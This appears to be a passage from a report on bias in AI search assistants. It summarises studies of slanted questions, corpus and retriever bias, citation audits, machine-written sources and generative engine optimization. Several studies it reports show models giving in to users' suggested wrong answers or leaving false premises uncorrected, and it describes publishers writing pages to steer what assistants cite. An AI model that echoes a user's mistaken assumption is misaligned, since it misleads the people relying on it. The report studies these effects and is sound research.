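This test, too, involved little retrieval. The researchers chose the documents, and in the one set-up where a reranker picked ten passages, the model received the same ten for all three wordings of a question. A live assistant might do worse, because a sceptical question could also bring back sceptical pages.

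#### FramingQA

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without retrieval. Each prompt contained a fixed description of a legal, medical or financial case, and the study varied the question about it. In one case, a customer wants to sue a chain whose local branch has closed and doesn't know which office to name. The correct category is "courts", and the questions include "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?"

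On multiple-choice questions, nine open-weight models scored 55% to 62% when the question named no option, 70% to 90% when it named the right option, and 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Larger models were usually less swayed by wrong suggestions. When the question suggested a wrong category without giving a reason, Llama 3.1 8B was right 34.3% of the time and the 70B version 61.0%.

The study's most striking result, that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly, is less informative because each case had more than 54 versions. Even a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all of 54 versions right only about 6% of the time. The models averaged 52% to 61% on these questions, barely better than guessing, so they would have failed this test even if wording had no effect.

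When a misleading premise was attached to an otherwise neutral question, the models' accuracy was 67% to 85%, higher than with no premise. This may be because the premises pointed to useful facts in the case. The models had to answer in a few tokens, without reasoning first, and none had more than 70 billion parameters.

### Assistants that write their own searches

When the language model writes the search queries, a user's assumption can influence every later search. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested both retrieval and generation by recording what each model found and what it answered. They built collections of 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from training. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between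 these runs and runs without a suggestion.

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Fall in runs where the search found opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |

The two GPT models often failed to find the evidence against the user's suggestion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found it as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, so their errors came later, in choosing which documents to open or in writing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 lost no accuracy.

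Fixing the search would therefore help some models but not others. The test probably overstates the danger for familiar subjects, because it uses invented people, and a model's training data contains nothing about them that could contradict the user.

### How people word their questions

These experiments matter only if people ask slanted questions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, gave 115 Americans a controversial topic, such as universal health care, and one of three tools: a conventional search page, a GPT-4 assistant, or the same assistant with links to its sources. All three tools searched the same 47 documents on the topic, 18 of them in favour and 20 against.

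The researchers counted each person's queries that fitted their existing view, subtracted those that opposed it, and divided by all their queries. The result averaged 1.5% with conventional search, 15.0% with the assistant and 16.2% with the assistant that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each, so assistant users made roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. A likely reason is that people type keywords such as "sanctuary cities" into a search box but ask an assistant whole questions, which have more room for an opinion.

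The extra one-sided queries didn't change people's reported attitudes or the balance of the essays they wrote afterwards. But assistant users favoured a new article on their own side over an opposing one by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for people using conventional search. The balanced corpus and a prompt that required neutral answers may have limited the harm. In a second experiment, with 213 people, an assistant that shared the user's opinion made queries even more one-sided. No study appears to have directly replicated the comparison with conventional search, and the assistant ran on a 2023 model.

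*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) supports part of the result with a much larger sample of 9,906 participants across 21 studies. People's beliefs predicted the direction of their search terms, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.34. On six assigned topics, only 9% to 34% of the terms leaned either way. In two studies of foods and drinks that people chose themselves, only 8% and 11% said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

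Opposed search terms changed people's beliefs. Among Dutch students told to search for the benefits of caffeine, 52% chose a caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those told to search for its risks. To check that the search results caused such differences, the researchers ran a test in which people believed they had used different terms but all saw the same results, and their beliefs didn't differ.

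Asking ChatGPT 3.5 questions worded in opposite directions had a similar effect, although its replies mentioned the other side. But people's own wording explains only a small part of why they keep their views. Each extra point of prior belief about caffeine predicted 0.64 points of later belief when people chose their own search terms, and 0.55 points when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

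### Changing the query, and what it costs

An operator can have a model rewrite a slanted question in neutral terms before the search, as many assistants already rewrite follow-up questions. The neutral question "How safe is the Mill Lane crossing?" might have the embedding (0.71, 0.71), which gives both passages a score of 0.88. Leung and Urminsky saw an AI version of Bing turn "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it didn't do this consistently, and searches about caffeine that were slanted in opposite directions on Bing still led users to different beliefs.

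Rewriting the question neutrally doesn't fix the generation problem if the model still reads the original. Giving the model only the neutral version would address both the search and generation problems, but a resident who wants a list of hazards for a complaint would then get a general assessment of the crossing. Rewriting also doesn't reliably fix the search. When Tang and colleagues translated the dialect questions back into mainstream English, the gap remained, and only the weaker retrievers improved.

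The assistant can instead keep the user's query and add a search for the opposite claim or for both sides. Leung and Urminsky tested a version of this with 193 people, alternating results for each person's own search terms with results for a search on caffeine's risks and benefits. Beliefs shifted by half a point, and people found the mixed results just as useful and relevant. The shift shows that the broader results had an effect, but not that people's beliefs became more accurate.

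The extra search for the opposite claim takes time, and its passages can displace others from the prompt. If the assistant inserts five passages, two or three of them may now concern a claim the user didn't ask about. Some questions, such as one about the Eiffel Tower's opening hours, have no opposite worth searching for. When a question has a settled answer, the second search may bring in misinformation that the first would not have returned.

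Relying on users to correct for this works less well. Before some people searched for caffeine's benefits or risks, Leung and Urminsky asked them to consider how the opposite search might affect their beliefs. This cut the difference between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. Letting people choose a second search produced no detectable improvement, though only 130 people took part. *MetaCues* (2026) tested cues meant to encourage critical engagement with AI search, and people who saw them asked a somewhat wider range of questions about music.

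Xiao and Yu told models to look for opposing evidence or to read both sides, and found that a model could open more of that evidence and still become less accurate. Operators who try such instructions should therefore check the answers as well as the search logs.

### Answering the question or correcting it

Answering a question as asked spreads the error if the question rests on a false assumption. A patient who asks why a useless remedy cures cancer first needs to hear that it doesn't. Yun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models corrected false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

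There are also good reasons to answer the question as asked. The resident preparing a complaint may already know about the injury record, and a debater may want the best arguments for one side. An assistant that challenges every premise is tiresome and will sometimes be wrong, especially if its corpus has little on the topic or is out of date.

How far the assistant challenges a question's presumption should depend on the evidence in the corpus. If a reliable passage contradicts the presumption, the assistant should correct it in the first sentence. If the search finds nothing on the point, the assistant should say so. If the presumption is partly true, the assistant can answer the question and add the most important fact on the other side. For the crossing, it can say that one driver in ten failed to stop in the survey, and that the council has recorded no injuries since the crossing opened.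 It can include the injury record only if it searched for more than the word "dangerous".

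## Bias: what the corpus, the retriever and the model each contribute

Bias is a systematic departure from a stated baseline. A single lopsided answer doesn't establish it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out over many answers. A charge of bias means little without a named baseline, and a search assistant has at least four plausible ones: the contents of its corpus, the best available evidence, public opinion, and the results of an ordinary search engine.

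The same answers can be fair by one baseline and biased by another. Suppose residents ask the council's assistant about the High Street closure in many different ways, and 60% of its answers favour keeping the street closed. If 60% of the corpus's passages about the closure also favour it, the assistant is unbiased relative to its corpus. If a survey finds that 45% of residents favour the closure, the answers lean 15 points towards it relative to public opinion. If 70% of the pages in an ordinary search favour it, the answers lean 10 points against it relative to those pages. Even the best evidence can't establish a correct percentage, because whether to keep the street closed depends partly on values.

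Researchers often use ordinary search as the baseline because its results are easy to collect, but search engines differ from one another. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sources on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), with most weight given to the top results. Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 against its own AI Overviews and, on a smaller set of 100 queries, only 0.14 against Bing's ordinary results. An assistant that closely matched Bing would therefore look very unusual to an auditor who used Google as the baseline.

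### The argument that a grounded assistant is neutral

People who call an assistant neutral because it "only reports its sources" rely on three premises:

1. The answer contains only what is in the passages.
2. The passages are representative of the corpus.
3. The corpus is representative of the evidence.

If all three premises were true, the answer would reflect the evidence, apart from differences of emphasis. But any one of them can be false even when the other two are true.

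In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured bias separately in the corpus, the search results and the answers. They wrote 200 political questions, each with a liberal and a conservative answer to choose from. Another 220 questions asked for a historical figure in a given occupation and offered a qualified man and woman, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy. The political score is the share of conservative choices minus the share of liberal ones, and the gender score is the share of women minus the share of men. Both scores range from −1 to +1.

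| What they measured | Political score | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0 | −0.49 |
| Top search result | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no passages | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one passage | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five passages | −0.25 | −0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no passages | −0.80 | −0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one passage | −0.32 | −0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, five passages | −0.42 | −0.48 |

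The political scores suggest that the answers drew on more than the passages. The models were instructed to choose based on the context. A model that always followed its one passage would have scored about −0.12, but Llama scored −0.30 and Qwen −0.32. The rest of the lean presumably came from the models' training.

The gender scores are evidence against the premise that retrieved passages represent the corpus. Men were the subject of about 75% of the profiles in the corpus but 90% of the top search results. Part of this gap may arise because the corpus figure counts every profile equally, while the search figure counts every occupation equally. But the search in the stance-score experiment also over-represented one group of documents.

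Whether a corpus represents the evidence depends on how its documents got there. If three-quarters of the people in a collection of historical profiles are men, that reflects both who could enter the occupations it covers and whose lives editors chose to write about. On the live web, publishers also decide what an assistant may use. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that never appeared among the sources of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, although ordinary Google search often returned them. All 21 had used a setting that tells Google not to train Gemini on their pages or use them to support its answers. Publishers may have good commercial reasons to do this, but it leaves some of the best-known news and science publishers out of the evidence.

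### When retrieval reduces bias and when it adds to it

Retrieval usually moves a model's answers towards the lean of the passages, so it reduces bias when the passages are more balanced than the model and increases it when they are less balanced. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, five passages from the balanced political corpus moved Llama's score from −0.72 to −0.25. On the gender questions, Llama was almost balanced without retrieval, at −0.07, but five passages from the male-dominated corpus moved it to −0.66.

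Mistral 7B's political answers also became more balanced with retrieval, although its overall score moved further from zero, from −0.23 without passages to −0.37 with five. The overall score counts each refusal as zero, and Mistral refused 65.5% of the political questions when it had no passages. Among the questions it did answer, its score went from about −0.65 to −0.38. The same calculation for Gemma 2 9B gives a change from about −0.91, based on only 22 answers, to −0.20. Retrieval made both models much more likely to take a side, and the overall score combines that change with the change in lean.

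#### Stereotypes in the documents

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, tested what happens when the corpus itself contains stereotypes. They used questions that the accompanying story doesn't answer. In one, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them was the secretary. The correct answer is "unknown". The score is

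100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers

If a model picks the woman 20 times in 100, the man 5 times and "unknown" 75 times, it scores 15.

The corpus consisted of 64,142 single sentences about gender, age, race and religion. Some stated a stereotype (women can't drive) and others reversed it (men can't drive). For each question, the search inserted ten sentences. The table gives gender scores for five of the 16 models.

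| Model | No documents | Stereotypes only | Both kinds | Reversed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 11.3 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.7 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.8 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −10.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | −0.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| o4-mini | 2.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

All 16 models scored higher with the stereotypes in the corpus, and for ten of them the rise was too large to attribute to chance. With both the stereotypes and the reversed stereotypes in the corpus, eight scored higher than they did without documents and eight scored lower. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala write that the reversed stereotypes lowered every model's score, but in their results three models, including o4-mini, scored slightly higher.

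The stereotypes had much less effect when the story stated who had taken the notes, so the risk is greatest when the context is insufficient and the model guesses instead of abstaining. The experiment also used an extreme corpus of thousands of bare stereotypes, which few operators would search. The scores indicate how far documents can shift a model's answers, and ordinary documents would probably shift them less.

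The result held for most categories in Chinese and Japanese, which the researchers tested with machine-translated sentences. The average Chinese gender score rose from 9.0 to 31.8 with stereotypes. The Japanese age score was already high, at 24.6, and didn't rise.

To reduce bias, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala recommend further training on pairs of better and worse answers. This lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score with stereotypes from 24.0 to 21.7. Having another model summarise the retrieved sentences in neutral language lowered it more, to 18.3. On the only other model tested with both, the two remedies left scores of about the same size but in opposite directions. Adding four worked examples to the prompt was unreliable and raised GPT-3.5's score from 14.5 to 25.2. These results fit the stance-score experiment on one-sided documents, where changing the passages helped more than instructing the model.

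#### Choosing passages to offset the model

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct bias by reranking. They first ran each model with many different mixtures of passages and fitted a simple formula to the results:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L*

*R* is the score of the answers, *E*₁ is the average lean of the passages in first position, *w*₁ is how strongly a passage in that position moves the answers, and *L* is roughly the model's own lean.

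Suppose an assistant inserts two passages, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and the model's own lean is −0.2. If the passages are balanced, the answers score −0.2. To bring the answers to zero, the passages in both positions need an average lean of +0.25, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, so 62.5% of them have to be conservative. An operator whose model leans one way therefore has to choose between balanced answers and passages that represent a balanced corpus.

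The reranking method, FARO, lowers the relevance score of passages that would push the answers further from balance, then picks the best passages for each question. It repeats this at 81 adjustment strengths and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias score is within 0.1 of zero. When the models answered with the selected passages, their actual scores fell within that range in 17 of 24 tests. With five passages, Qwen's political score went from −0.42 to −0.04 and its gender score from −0.48 to −0.09. Gemma's political score hardly moved.

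The method needs every passage to be labeled with the side it supports. Like the stance score, it considers only the total across answers, so single answers can still be one-sided. Equal totals are a sensible target only because Zhao and colleagues wrote questions on which neither option was better. On a question with a settled answer, the method would create false balance.

### Which sites AI search cites

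On the live web, auditors can't inspect the whole corpus, but they can count the sites an assistant cites. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from about 24,000 conversations people had with AI search models between March and May 2025. News outlets received 9% of the citations. The table describes those news citations.

| Provider | Share going to its 20 most cited outlets | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | High-quality |
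|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations. Most of the remaining citations for all three providers went to outlets that Yang classed as centrist. Yang didn't put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI search caused the concentration. He notes that earlier audits of ordinary search also found that a few popular outlets dominated and that the results leaned left.

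*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI engines gave an average of 4.3 links per answer, compared with 10.3 for traditional search, and spread them slightly more evenly across sites. Of all the sites in the study, 37% appeared only in AI results. Every engine's sources leaned left on average, including those of Google and Bing. The AI engines' sources were no more credible overall than those of Google and Bing.

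For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results from 243 countries. Google's AI Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources than ordinary results did, and more centrist and right-leaning ones. They also cited more low-credibility sources. Both kinds of search could still lean left, with AI Overviews closer to the centre.

Audits have produced conflicting results on whether AI search favours large sites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ordinary search did. Grossman and colleagues, who ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, found the opposite. The difference was only 1.3 percentage points when they counted every source, so a different mix of countries and queries could easily reverse it. It was larger for the first source listed, which came from the top 1,000 sites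 for 52.7% of queries with ordinary search and 40.0% with AI Overviews. Gemini used popular sites less than either ordinary search or AI Overviews did.

The audits agree more that AI search uses different sites from ordinary search. In Grossman and colleagues' data, on average 18% of the sources returned by either ordinary Google search or AI Overviews appeared in both. Two runs of the same query through AI Overviews shared 66%, so random variation explains some of the difference but not most of it. Google's AI features cited government and educational sites less often than its ordinary search did, and cited Google's own sites, such as YouTube, more often. For questions about American politicians, 10.6% of the rated sources in ordinary search had questionable credibility, compared with 11.4% for AI Overviews and 15.0% for Gemini.

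The assistants also differed in how readily they took sides. AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no on 33.4% of debate questions, such as whether to restrict meat consumption to limit global warming. Gemini did so on 5.6%. The two also retrieved different pages, so the gap can't be attributed to the model or its instructions alone.

#### What outlet ratings can and cannot show

Political ratings apply to whole outlets, so a football report in a left-leaning newspaper counts as a left-leaning citation. Ratings can show a pattern across thousands of citations, but they can't show that a particular page is slanted or false, or that the answer repeats its slant. These audits didn't test whether answers took on the political leaning of the outlets they cited.

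The ratings also measure different things. Yang's political scores are based on links shared by more than 1.5 million Twitter users whose accounts researchers had matched to American voter records. An outlet scores −1 if only Democrats share its links and +1 if only Republicans do. The score therefore describes an outlet's American audience and may be a poor guide to its content. By this measure, the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and the internet meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme all count as left-leaning.

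The other three audits used Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets for credibility and political leaning but has many gaps. Zhang, Ye and colleagues filled in 51% of the scores with the average for the outlet's category. Wikipedia received nearly a third of the citations they could rate, so its score strongly affected every average. Bing came out as the most credible engine partly because 28% of its rated sites were bing.com, which has a good score. For Grossman and colleagues' questions about politicians, only about half of the sources had a rating.

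Even if outlets' political leanings were rated perfectly, researchers would still have to choose a baseline for measuring bias. Yang calls the pattern he found a "pronounced liberal bias", which implies that left- and right-leaning outlets should appear about equally often. Another researcher might compare the citations with the outlets' share of original reporting, their readership or their record of accuracy, and each comparison could give a different result.

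Users seem unlikely to push companies towards citing any particular balance of news outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the outlets predicted which answer people preferred. People tended to prefer the longer answer.

### Machine-written pages and authorship labels

Language models now write many of the pages that assistants retrieve. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Pangram flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

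The true share of machine-written pages is probably higher. In a test, Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, about 23% of them would be machine-written. That estimate assumes that all 105 articles were machine-written, which Allaham and Diakopoulos couldn't confirm.

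A machine-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and a knowledgeable person may have checked it. The audit also didn't compare assistants with ordinary search, so it can't show whether assistants select such pages more often or the pages are just common in search results. The concern is greater for contested questions, because a model can write ten versions of one argument in minutes, and in the GroupQA experiments, paraphrases of a single paragraph could change a model's answer.

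Models respond to what they are told about a page's author. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, gave three older models ten passages per question, only one of which contained the answer. In one test, humans had written every passage, and only the author labels changed. When the useful passage was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, 57.4% of the passages that Llama 3 8B cited for a typical question were the right one, compared with 45.7% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. The models also favoured passages labelled as human-written when a machine had written all of them.

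The labels mostly affected which passages the models credited. The share of correct answers changed by less than three points, and not always in the same direction. Other researchers have reported that models prefer machine-written text, and Abolghasemi offers the preference for human labels as a competing explanation of how models choose. A preference for human labels offers little protection, because a publisher can put a person's name on a machine-written page. The models still favoured passages with human labels when Abolghasemi used invented personal names for those labels.

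### How publishers write to be retrieved

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing and arranging web pages so that AI assistants retrieve and cite them. It developed from search engine optimization, which aims for a high place in ordinary results. Publishers have a strong reason to try it because people who read an AI summary are less likely to click through to the sites below it. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew study from July 2025 in which users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one.

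Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that the pages cited in AI results were easier to read than those in ordinary search, with an average American school grade level of about 14.6 compared with 18.2. They also had slightly more structured layouts, and sites that appeared only in AI results tended to have more outgoing links. Publishers might try similar changes, but these are small differences between groups of pages. They don't show that simplifying a page would get it cited, because clear writing may go along with other qualities that matter more.

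Experiments on the practice have produced mixed results. Grossman and colleagues cite three studies that found some potential, including one by Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term. They also cite a study by Puerto and colleagues that disputes its effectiveness. Success is also hard to measure. AI Overviews replace about a fifth of their sources when someone repeats the same query, and changes to the query as small as adding a question mark alter the sources further. A publisher who rewrites a page and then sees it cited may only be seeing this variation.

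If writing pages to attract assistants does work, it adds a bias unrelated to the evidence, because the best-placed pages will belong to whoever spends the most on placement. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe companies that publish machine-written lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. A fixed corpus is less exposed to this bias, but a corpus that automatically adds new pages from approved sites will also add any that were written to attract assistants.
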